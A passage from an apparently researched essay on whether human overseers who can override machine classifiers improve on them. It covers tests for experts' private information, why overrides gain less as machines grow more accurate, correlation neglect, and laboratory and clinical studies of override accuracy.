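The reports are equally common and reliable in both rows, but they are worth about ten times as much in the first. There they remove about a sixth of all the machine's errors, although they cover only 2% of its cases, while in the second row they mostly confirm labels that were already right. A broken leg is a more extreme version of the first row, since it makes a prediction of "cinema" wrong nearly every time.

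### Testing for private information

An expert can be less accurate than the machine and still have information that the machine lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two factors and some noise. The machine has a precise measurement of the first factor but no data on the second. The expert sees both, but registers only whether each is high or low. The machine can be much more accurate than the expert, even though only the expert has any information about the second factor.

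One test of whether an expert has private information uses pairs of cases that look identical to the machine. Suppose two patients have the same recorded data, but a doctor sends one home and admits the other. If the doctor has no private information, the choice between them is arbitrary, and swapping the two decisions is as likely to remove errors as to add them. Swapping will usually add errors if the doctor does have private information. The test makes many random sets of swaps and checks how often the swapped decisions turn out as good as the real ones. Its null hypothesis is that the expert's decision and the outcome are independent once the machine's inputs are known.

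Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared doctors' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk calculated from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient had to come back within 30 days.

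By this measure the doctors were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors. But the doctors did have private information. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. It added errors in 42 of these and removed them in 2, whereas without private information the split should have been about even.

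The test can't show what the doctors knew, but Alur and colleagues mention a plausible candidate, which is whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them, and a patient's electronic record may not list them, but a doctor can ask the patient.

The patients in a pair are identical on all nine facts, so a doctor can't pass this test by using those facts better. The test therefore detects an information asymmetry, not a capability asymmetry. But it needs identical or nearly identical cases, which are hard to find when the machine's input is something like an X-ray.

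Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, avoid this problem by grouping cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable". Within such a group, no algorithm from a chosen class makes predictions that vary noticeably with the outcome. If the expert's verdicts do vary with it, they contain something those algorithms don't capture. They prove that using the verdicts then makes the squared error within the group lower than that of any algorithm in the class, by at least four times the square of the covariance between verdict and outcome (apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping). The expert could have private information or a better way of reading the same data, so this version of the test no longer separates the two kinds of asymmetry.

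One of their case studies used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. All eight gave a positive verdict on the same 148 patients, and the published rates imply that 106 of these were ill and 42 healthy. Three radiologists, who had seen only the X-rays, had also judged these patients. If their verdicts had replaced the algorithms' label, the results would have been as follows:

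| Radiologist | Healthy patients correctly cleared | Ill patients wrongly cleared | Net change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three radiologists could tell ill patients from healthy ones better than the algorithms, which couldn't separate them at all within this group. But their overrides would have been right only about half the time. When the first radiologist called a patient healthy, the probability of illness fell from 72% to 49%, so changing the label to "healthy" would have been right only 51% of the time. By the theorem, the radiologist's judgment still lowers the squared error by at least 0.012, from 0.203.

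*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the bleeding data. It sorts the patients into seven groups that no simple decision tree could divide further. The doctors' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within groups. Adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the squared error on 724 new patients from 0.144 to 0.136, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

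They then tried to find rules for consulting doctors only where it helped. One rule used doctors' judgment for only one group of patients and decided the other 86% of cases automatically. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the doctors. The rule avoided many unnecessary admissions, but it fell short of clinical guidelines, which call for admitting at least 99% of the patients who need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, without consulting doctors, would have given similar rates in the full set of patients, about 97% and 57%. Most of the rule's advantage over the doctors therefore seems to come from the automatic decisions rather than from asking doctors about the right patients.

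Passing the test is therefore necessary for a human to add private information, but it doesn't guarantee that their overrides will raise accuracy. The test also needs outcomes that the decision doesn't alter or hide. The bleeding study partly met this requirement because a different specialist decided whether to give urgent treatment, and the researchers could see which patients came back after being sent home.

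The test is harder to apply in college advising, where the adviser's action is meant to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it by checking whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results in ways that the administrative data can't explain. That is a necessary condition for advisers to be using expertise to choose whom to help.

An override can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. If an operator changes "target" to "not a target", nobody may ever inspect the object. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that it is impossible to identify the better-informed of two agents when decisions are sequential and nobody sees what the rejected actions would have led to. The prospects improve if decision makers must also forecast the consequences of the actions they take. An organisation could ask its overseers for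 these forecasts, but it would still need to find out what happened.

### Broken legs that aren't there

A common objection to giving people an override on these grounds is that they find too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula therefore make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Even a low rate of false exceptions can cancel the benefit of real ones. In the example with 10,000 objects, the reports led to a net gain of 78 correct labels in the more favourable case. On the other 9,800 objects the machine is right 95.7% of the time, so nearly every override without good evidence spoils a correct label. About 85 such overrides would erase the gain, and the overseer would make that many by seeing a false exception in fewer than one in a hundred of these ordinary cases.

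Private information can also be irrelevant. Alur and colleagues cite research which found that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The judges knew the game's result, which a sentencing formula wouldn't have included, but the result had nothing to do with the offenders.

Meehl's own example suggests that part of the answer is facts like a broken leg, which anyone can check and whose effect on a trip to the cinema hardly needs an expert to judge. Clinicians who feel that a patient is somehow different from the others in the table have neither advantage. Meehl's reply in the 1954 book was to keep a record of how often they are right when they have this feeling. If they still do worse than the table in those cases, others should ignore the feeling, however strong it is. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians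 might gain an advantage by departing from formulas more sparingly, but noted that nobody had studied this adequately.

Alur's later studies found that experts can have private information even when a simple formula is more accurate, so a poor record of overrides doesn't prove that the experts know nothing useful. They may just be acting on too many weak hunches along with the strong evidence. The remedy would then be to require stronger evidence for an override, and perhaps to have experts name the fact behind each one, so that the organisation can compare the accuracy of overrides based on "the patient takes blood thinners" with that of overrides based on "this one looks different".

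### When the machine gets the same data

Information that only the human has stops being private once somebody gives it to the machine. In Hemmer's first experiment, the researchers deliberately withheld the photographs from the AI, but a model that could process images might have used them too. A new risk score could include blood thinners as a tenth fact if somebody asked every patient about them.

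The same goes for another of Alur, Raghavan and Shah's case studies. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an "escape room", a physical puzzle game, and guessed whether each group had got out. The best of four sets of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. The human guesses still added information to the algorithm's predictions. But the people saw the whole photograph, while the algorithm used only those features, so a classifier given the photograph itself might have found some of what they saw.

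Amin and colleagues use a simple model to show how the machine's access to data limits what the human can add. Human and machine each use equally informative facts, and the machine picks its facts at random from those it can access. Suppose the machine can access 50 facts, and the human knows 20, of which 10 are among those 50. A machine that uses 10 facts will share about 2 of them with the human, who then has 18 to add. A machine that uses all 50 shares 10, which leaves the human 10 to add. The machine can't reduce that number further without new sources. If a new sensor lets it use 8 of those 10 facts, the human has only 2 left to add.

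Having access to a fact isn't always enough for a classifier to use it. A classifier that learns only from past cases may have a field for broken legs and still not learn how they affect the outcome, if hardly anyone in its data had one. A general-purpose language model wouldn't need such examples, because its training text includes plenty about injuries, but somebody would still have to tell it that a particular person had a broken leg.

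Any result from Alur's test therefore applies only to the inputs the machine had at the time. The doctors who passed it knew something the nine facts in the score didn't contain. If the hospital adds a tenth fact to the score, it needs to run the test again.

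## Why does an override gain less as the machine becomes more accurate?

New data can give the machine information that only the overseer had, so overrides gain less. They also gain less when the machine improves for some other reason, even if the overseer keeps every advantage they had. There are fewer errors left to catch, and each override needs stronger evidence to justify it. An overseer who keeps overriding at the old rate starts to lower accuracy.

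### Fewer errors and a higher bar

Overrides can't remove more errors than the machine makes, so they can add at most 10 percentage points to the accuracy of a machine that is right 90% of the time, and at most 1 point to one that is right 99% of the time. If this were the only cause, the gain would shrink in proportion to the machine's errors. The overseer with *d*′ = 1.5 who sees only the label adds 1.2 points to the 90% machine, so they would then add 0.12 points to the 99% machine.

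Overrides add only about 0.004 points, because the evidence needed to justify one rises with the machine's accuracy, *a*. With two equally common classes and equally serious errors, the evidence against the label must be stronger than *a*/(1 − *a*) to 1. That is 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy, 19 to 1 at 95% and 99 to 1 at 99%. If the overseer's impression is 20 to 1 against a label from the 90% machine, the label is wrong with a probability of 69%. With the same impression, a label from the 99% machine is still right with a probability of 83%, so the overseer should keep it.

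Overriding a more accurate machine takes stronger evidence, which the overseer has less often. This overseer has strong enough evidence to correct 24% of the errors when the machine is 90% accurate, 11% when it is 95% accurate and 1% when it is 99% accurate. In 100,000 cases, the 99% accurate machine makes 1,000 errors. The overseer corrects about 10 of them but also changes about 7 of the 99,000 correct labels to wrong ones. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore cuts the machine's errors by a factor of 10 but the net gain from overrides by a factor of more than 300.

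### An overseer whose habits stay the same

Those figures assume that the overseer raises the bar as the machine improves. The operator from the first example, who catches 60% of errors and reverses 5% of correct labels, might not. If both rates stay the same, 1,000 cases turn out as follows:

| Machine accuracy | Errors caught | Correct labels spoiled | Net change in correct labels | Final accuracy |
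|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | +80 | 88.0% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +15 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 | 93.3% |
| 99% | 6 | 49.5 | −43.5 | 94.7% |

Each extra point of machine accuracy lowers the gain by *h* + *f*, or 0.65 points, and the gain reaches zero at the break-even accuracy of 92.3%. Above that accuracy, overrides do more harm than good. An organisation that tracks only the final labels may not notice, because final accuracy still rises as the machine improves. Final accuracy cannot exceed 95%, because the operator would reverse 5% of the labels even if the machine were perfect.

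With the 99% machine, the operator can gain accuracy only by reversing fewer correct labels. Even if they caught all 10 errors, spoiling 49.5 correct labels would leave a net loss of 39.5 labels. To break even while still catching 60% of errors, they could reverse only about 6 in every 1,000 correct labels, which would take a sensitivity to the machine's errors of about 2.8 instead of the present 1.9. If their sensitivity can't improve, their best policy is to override only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely if the machine is wrong as if it is right. They would then catch 7% of the errors and gain about a third of a label per 1,000 cases.

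An operator might fail to adjust because the images, and the correct labels that seem wrong, look the same as before. Unless somebody shows the operator the new machine's record, they have little reason to distrust impressions that used to be good enough. The loss of accuracy can be large when the machine is strong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an experiment on detecting lies, people guided by a model that was right 90% of the time scored only 76%.

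### When the machine shows its evidence

The higher bar reduces the gain most when the machine gives only a label. The next table shows the best possible gain for an overseer with *d*′ = 1.5, first with the label alone and then with the strength of the machine's evidence as well. It assumes that the classes are balanced and that the noise in the overseer's evidence is independent of the noise in the machine's. The share of errors removed is the net gain divided by the machine's error rate.

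| Machine accuracy | Gain, label only | Share of errors removed | Gain, graded evidence | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.9 points | 24% | 7.0 points | 35% |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 12% | 3.1 points | 31% |
| 95% | 0.25 points | 5% | 1.5 points | 29% |
| 99% | 0.004 points | 0.4% | 0.27 points | 27% |

As the machine becomes more accurate, the gain in percentage points shrinks in both cases because there are fewer errors to remove. The share of errors removed falls sharply with the bare label, but with graded evidence it falls slowly and, in this model, levels off at about a quarter.

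The difference again comes from the machine's doubtful labels, which the overseer can identify only if the machine shows its evidence. About 3% of the labels from the 99% accurate machine rest on odds below 9 to 1, but those labels contain about 74% of its errors.

The data on distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues show the same pattern. They used a statistical model to merge human and machine judgements, with and without the machine's confidence scores. On the least distorted photographs, where accuracy was highest, adding the scores raised the accuracy of the merged judgements from 91.1% to 93.3%, removing about 25% of the errors. On the most distorted ones, it raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.8%, removing about 16%. The scores were still valuable on the easier images, although a statistical model uses them more consistently than most people would.

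### Shared evidence leaves less room

Independence between the overseer's evidence and the machine's matters more as the machine improves. The overseer's evidence is useful only if the evidence correlation *r* is below *d*′_H/*d*′_M, and this limit falls as *d*′_M rises with the machine's accuracy. For this overseer, the limit is 0.89 when the machine is 80% accurate, 0.585 at 90%, 0.46 at 95% and 0.32 at 99%.

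Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of around 0.4 between people and image classifiers. At that correlation, the overseer's graded evidence can raise accuracy by at most 3.0 points when the machine is 80% accurate, 0.45 points at 90% and 0.03 points at 95%. At 99%, the highest correlation at which the overseer's evidence helps is below 0.4, so giving it any positive weight would lower accuracy. The steady 27% to 35% in the table therefore depends on the overseer having separate evidence, such as a second sensor or a phone call. With a correlation of 0.4, an overseer looking at the same image as a 99% accurate machine would need to be right more than about 82% of the time alone for their impressions to help.

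The correlation may also rise as the machine improves. Hong, Lamberson and Page (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles*, argue that larger and more detailed datasets cover more of what people go by, so algorithms trained on them become both more accurate and more similar to people in their predictions. They call this the accuracy-correlation effect. Their examples concern predictions of a number. A human's errors have a variance of 6, and the best weighted average of human and algorithm reduces the algorithm's squared error by these amounts:

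| | Errors have a covariance of −1 | Errors have a covariance of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm has half the human's squared error | 48% | 23% |
| Algorithm has a sixth of the human's squared error | 44% | 1% |

Making the algorithm more accurate barely reduces the human's contribution if the two tend to err in opposite directions, but nearly eliminates it if they tend to err in the same direction. In the second case, the human's prediction gets a weight of less than 5%.

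Hong and colleagues find that when errors are independent, a human reduces an algorithm's squared error by 9% even if the algorithm is ten times as accurate as the human. The 99% machine is about ten times as accurate as the overseer by this measure, yet the overseer's graded evidence removes 27% of the machine's wrong labels. The reduction in wrong labels is larger because the machine errs only when the noise is extreme, and reducing the noise a little makes extreme cases much rarer.

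### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also count shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. For example, a doctor might see a shadow on an X-ray and then treat an AI's warning as separate evidence of disease, even though the warning is based on the same shadow.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The best description of their judgements was a model in which they gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The paper shows that people can do worse with the AI than without it if they neglect the overlap between its evidence and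 their own, but not merely because they give its evidence too little weight.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) works out how the effects of the same two mistakes change as the machine improves. In its model, evidence consists of separate, equally informative cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the human also has. Trust is the weight the human gives the machine's evidence, divided by the weight Bayes' theorem would give it under the human's own beliefs about the overlap, so full trust is 1. The main results apply to a human who sees the strength of the machine's evidence and ignores the overlap completely.

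With full trust, such a human simply adds the two log likelihood ratios. Write *H* for the human's squared sensitivity and *M* for the machine's. The centres of the two classes in the sum are *H* + *M* apart, as they would be without any overlap. But the noise in the shared cues now counts twice, which adds 2λ*M* to the variance. Squaring the distance and dividing by the variance gives

team *d*′² = (*H* + *M*)²/(*H* + *M* + 2λ*M*)

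The team beats the machine alone if this is larger than *M*. Multiplying out, cancelling, and writing *k* for the ratio *M*/*H* leaves

1 + *k* > 2λ*k*²

At an overlap of 0.5, the condition is 1 + *k* > *k*², which holds until *k* reaches 1.618. A human who is right 76% of the time has a *d*′ of 1.41, so *H* is 2. The limit for *M* is then 3.24, which means a *d*′ of 1.80 and an accuracy of 81.6%. A machine above that limit is more accurate than the team, even if it is less than six percentage points more accurate than the human.

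The team can also be less accurate than the human alone. By the same steps, this happens when *M* < (2λ − 1)*H*, so the overlap has to exceed 0.5 and the machine has to be weak. For example, with an overlap of 0.9, a human who is right 76% of the time and a machine that is right 69% of the time form a team that is right about 75.3% of the time. Kong and colleagues call this region "impairment", the region where the team is best "complementarity", and the region where the machine alone is best "automation". As the overlap grows, complementarity shrinks from both ends.

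Lower trust protects the human from a weak machine that repeats what they already know, but it also makes them underuse a strong machine's evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, the machine alone outperforms the team once its accuracy passes 81.6%, and halving the trust lowers that threshold to 80.0%. Below half trust, a sufficiently accurate machine outperforms the team even if the human and the machine share no cues.

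An ideal combiner never does worse than the machine, because it can always give the human's evidence no weight. For the 76% human and the 81.6% machine, the best weights give 82.0% accuracy. The human who neglects the overlap gets 81.6%, no better than the machine alone. If the overlap stays at 0.5 and the machine improves to 84.1%, it has all the human's cues, so the ideal combiner only matches it, while the human who neglects the overlap lowers accuracy to 82.9%. The automation region is therefore a consequence of how people use the evidence. In an earlier paper, Amin and colleagues, the same six researchers, concluded that machines that keep improving will end up in this region unless people also get better at using them.

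If the machine improves by picking up more cues at random from a fixed pool, the overlap stays the same on average. The evidence correlation still rises, because in this model it equals λ*d*′_M/*d*′_H. Suppose the overseer with *d*′ = 1.5 has a fifth of the cues in the pool, so the overlap is 0.2. The correlation is then 0.22 with the 80% machine, 0.34 with the 90% machine and 0.44 with the 95% machine, just under the limit of 0.46. At 95.3% accuracy, the machine has every cue in the pool, so the overseer has nothing to add.

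### The same habits with two different machines

Kong and colleagues tested the model on ChatBench, an existing dataset in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered first without help, then saw a response from one of two 2024 AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and gave a final answer. In the 2,199 cases where the AI recommended a definite answer, people were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI.

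Compared with the AI alone, the two groups came out differently. The paper counts the cases in which only the final answer was right and those in which only the AI was right, and from these we can estimate *h* and *f*:

| | Llama-3.1-8b | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,039 | 1,160 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy of people's final answers | 79.5% | 85.1% |
| AI wrong, final answer right | 74 | 51 |
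| AI right, final answer wrong | 66 | 89 |
| Estimated *h* | 33% | 38% |
| Estimated *f* | 8.1% | 8.7% |

People treated the two models almost identically. Both pairs of rates imply a break-even accuracy of about 81%. Llama's accuracy was slightly below that, and people's final answers were about as accurate as Llama's own. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy was well above break-even, and people's final answers were 3.3 points less accurate than the model's. This is the fixed-habits problem in real data, although different people used each model, so nobody could adjust as their AI improved.

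Kong and colleagues also found no sign that people responded differently to the two models after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. The groups differed in how much people gained over working alone, and the AI's accuracy explained about 93% of that difference, with a wide margin of error.

The main fault seems to have been too little trust. Kong and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of the weight it deserved. The evidence on correlation neglect, which means counting shared evidence twice, is weaker. The preferred estimates of overlap are only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so there was little to double-count. A second method gave much higher estimates, with GPT-4o above Llama. Kong and colleagues can reject complete neglect, but they can't tell from the data how much people allowed for the overlap.

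Trusting the AI more would have made people more accurate with GPT-4o, the stronger AI, but not with Llama. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, their final answers followed the AI about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the person's stated confidence against the AI's record on the question followed the AI about 92% of the time. It raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, just below the accuracy of GPT-4o alone. For Llama, a similar rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. People could read Llama's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, which the rule could not do.

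### Errors that people spot easily

All the calculations for the *d*′ = 1.5 overseer assume that the errors remaining as the machine improves are as hard to recognise as the earlier ones, but they might be easier. Suppose a 99% accurate machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and 4 are glaring, such as a school bus labelled as a tank. If the overseer recognises all 4 and mistakes only 1 in 2,000 correct labels for a glaring error, they would gain about 3.5 correct labels per 1,000 cases. This equals 35% of the machine's errors, compared with 0.4% in the table, and the overseer needs nothing from the machine beyond its label.

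Hong and colleagues expect people to keep adding value for a similar reason. Algorithms learn from past data, which may be no guide after a pandemic or a change in the law, whereas people can reason by analogy and about causes. In one of their examples, the algorithm is four times as accurate as the human on ordinary cases, and the human is ten times as accurate on atypical ones. With the error sizes they assume, handing an atypical case to the human removes six times as much squared error as handing over an ordinary case adds. If 1 case in 100 is atypical and the human spots all of these, they can also wrongly take over up to 6 ordinary cases in 100 before accuracy suffers. They can be wrong this often only because the algorithm's mistakes are very large. When the output is a label that is simply right or wrong, more than half of the overrides must still be correct to improve accuracy.

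It is less clear whether people spot the remaining errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who used a risk score to decide which calls to follow up. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval, so they could evidently recognise some errors. But their overrides improve accuracy only if *h*/*f* exceeds the odds that a recommendation is right, and those odds rise as the score improves.

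In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they rejected wrong suggestions only about 1.7 times as often as right ones. Even if every rejection of a wrong suggestion had led to the right answer, these overrides would have improved accuracy only if the AI was right less than 63% of the time. In fact, people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

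Liu and colleagues had more success with uncertain cases by keeping the human's judgement separate. When an image classifier's confidence was 0.6 or lower, they replaced its label with a person's. This raised accuracy significantly, and more than pairing the classifier with another machine did, although the person was less accurate than either machine. The people in the other study had seen the AI's suggestions, which may be why they caught so few of its errors.

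### Grave errors and weak spots

A small gain can still be worth having if each error is serious. A 99% accurate machine makes 10,000 errors per million cases. An overseer with graded evidence removes about 2,700 of them, or one for every 360 or so cases checked, and an organisation might well pay for that if lives depended on the labels. With only the bare label, the overseer removes about 36, or one for every 28,000 cases. That would be hard to justify, and a single lapse of attention in every 28,000 cases would cancel the gain.

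Overrides also help more when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If a false "target" label is again ten times as bad as a missed target, the overseer needs evidence of only about 10 to 1, instead of 99 to 1, to reverse a "target" label from the 99% machine. In 100,000 balanced cases, the overseer corrects about 109 of the 500 false "target" labels but adds about 560 missed targets. Accuracy falls by almost half a percentage point, but the total harm from errors falls by about 10%. As with rare targets, though, the designers could do better by moving the machine's cutoff, which would reduce the total harm by almost half without an overseer.

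A machine with high average accuracy can also be weak on part of the stream. It could be right 99% of the time overall but only 80% of the time on the 4% of images taken at night. An overseer who applied the 99 to 1 bar everywhere would gain almost nothing. An overseer who knew about the weakness could lower the bar to 4 to 1 for the night images and gain 4.9 points there, or 0.19 points overall. That overall gain is about 50 times the gain in the table, again from a bare label, and it removes about a fifth of the machine's errors.

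This works only if the overseer sees well enough at night. If darkness reduces their sensitivity to 0.5, the gain on the night images drops from 4.9 points to less than 0.1, even with the bar in exactly the right place. To find where overrides still help, an organisation should therefore break down the overseer's accuracy by the same categories as the machine's.

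## Do people who can override a machine in fact improve on it?

An overseer who chose the right threshold for overriding the machine would, on average, do at least as well as the machine, but in experiments people often do worse. The simplest of these experiments take place in laboratories, where researchers can fix the machine's sensitivity and measure the person's.

### Overriding on weak evidence

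Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people to judge whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each dot in an orange image had only a 52% chance of being orange. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an automated aid that gave its answer first. They knew from the instructions that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

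Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% if they had always copied its answers.

Bartlett and McCarley then calculated how sensitive each participant and the aid could have been together under seven rules for combining their judgements. The table compares each rule's prediction with the sensitivity that participants actually reached, pooled over three experiments:

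| Rule for combining the two judgements | Predicted *d*′ compared with observed *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each party's evidence by its sensitivity | 1.00 higher |
| Weight both parties' evidence equally | 0.92 higher |
| See only the aid's label, and set the best criterion for each label | 0.69 higher |
| Answer "orange" unless both say "blue" | 0.46 higher |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive party | 0.29 higher |
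| Follow the aid in a random 93% of disagreements | 0.11 higher |
| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 0.27 lower |

Participants did slightly worse than probability matching and somewhat better than the coin toss, the two least efficient of the seven rules. Judging by the average scores, participants did about as well as if they had followed the aid in a random two-thirds of disagreements.

Participants may not have been choosing at random. Two explanations fitted the data equally well. In one, each person followed the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, anywhere from none to all. In the other, people moved their criterion in the right direction after each label, but only about half as far as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the second, partly because it attributes the same habit to nearly everyone and partly because earlier experiments had also found shifts that were too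 small. If they are right, participants overrode the aid when the evidence against it was about 3.5 to 1, but overriding an aid that is right 93% of the time should require about 13 to 1.

In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed the strength of its evidence, with messages such as "Orange 2.14". This could have helped a great deal, but the aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 and 0.58 in those experiments, about as much as in the one where it gave only a colour (0.55). Participants seem to have ignored the number. Li and Steyvers's participants did benefit from seeing an AI's confidence, so the format may matter. A score of 2.14 is hard to interpret if you know only that higher means stronger.

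The aid's evidence was a random number drawn according to the image's true colour, so its noise was independent of the participant's. The experiment therefore isolates fairly well where people set their criterion, but it doesn't test how they cope when their evidence overlaps with the machine's.

The same researchers later tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2021). Only the two more reliable aids improved people's performance. But people made close to the best possible use of the 60% aid, and their use of the aids became highly inefficient as reliability rose.

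An aid barely better than chance deserves little weight, so people who mostly rely on their own judgment treat it about right. To justify overriding an aid, a person's own evidence must favor the other answer by more than 1.5 to 1 if the aid is 60% accurate, 5.7 to 1 if it is 85% accurate and 24 to 1 if it is 96% accurate. Someone who always overrode at 3.5 to 1 would be a little too cautious with the 60% aid and far too bold with the 96% aid.

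The rarity of errors may also matter. The 96% aid is wrong only once in 25 trials, which gives people little practice at recognising its mistakes. An experiment that varies reliability changes both the correct threshold for overriding the aid and the number of errors people see, so it can't separate the two effects.

More realistic tasks have produced no better results. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people looked for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance was closest to the coin toss and was similar in all three experiments, which varied when the aid gave its answer, how certain people were of what to look for, and how often a knife was present. An ideal overseer would have adjusted a good deal as knives became rarer.

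*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a facial recognition system. The assisted people consistently did worse than the system alone, although they could have matched it by never overriding it. Their performance was again closest to the least efficient rules. The person and the system were comparing the same faces, so their evidence probably overlapped. That would limit what the person could add, but it can't by itself explain why assisted people did worse than the system.

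### Who is more accurate alone

These laboratory results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of the evidence concerns people who could overrule a machine.

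The average conceals large differences:

| Experiments | Human and AI together, against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| AI more accurate alone | −0.54 |
| Human more accurate alone | +0.46 |

One of the experiments in the collection illustrates the last two rows. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points less than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 points more than the AI alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds, and more if they also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

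Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate in general are also better at telling when to trust the machine. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the losses. When the AI is more accurate than the person, settling their disagreements at random already lowers accuracy, so the losses could arise if people were merely as unselective as they were with the coloured dots. The gains are more informative because random choices could never produce them. In the experiments that showed gains, people must have chosen fairly well which advice to take.

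Comparing experiments can't establish why people chose well, because birds may offer better clues to the AI's mistakes than hotel reviews do. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor displaying its confidence had a significant effect on the pooled results.

These experiments are now old, and the findings were already changing while researchers were running them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. One might have expected better AI or better-informed users to close the gap.

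The follow-up suggests that neither has happened. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and covers only experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrank the second effect to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

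Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used in that second comparison. The rest came from experiments that never measured the AI alone, so they don't show whether the human improved on the machine.

Results were better where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because they examined many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons. The outcomes also include speed and creative quality, not only accuracy. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is therefore poor evidence that people have become worse at overriding. Pooled effects are a direct test of complementary performance, but they don't show how many errors people caught or how many correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

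### Clinicians who kept their first answer

Campagner and colleagues do give those counts, for seven studies of diagnosis. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. Three of the seven studies showed complementary performance. In the other four, Human Correction failed: when clinicians kept their own diagnosis against the AI's, they were wrong more often than right.

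Knee MRI scans are one of the failures. Radiologists rightly held out against the AI 202 times and wrongly 238 times. In the colorectal endoscopy study, one of the successes, endoscopists rightly held out 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Adding the rarer cases in which clinicians reversed an answer they had first agreed with gives the catch rate *h* and the false override rate *f* for every study:

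| Study | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Final decision | *h* | *f* | Overrides that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 70.0% | 59.3% | 66.4% | 29% | 17% | 41% |
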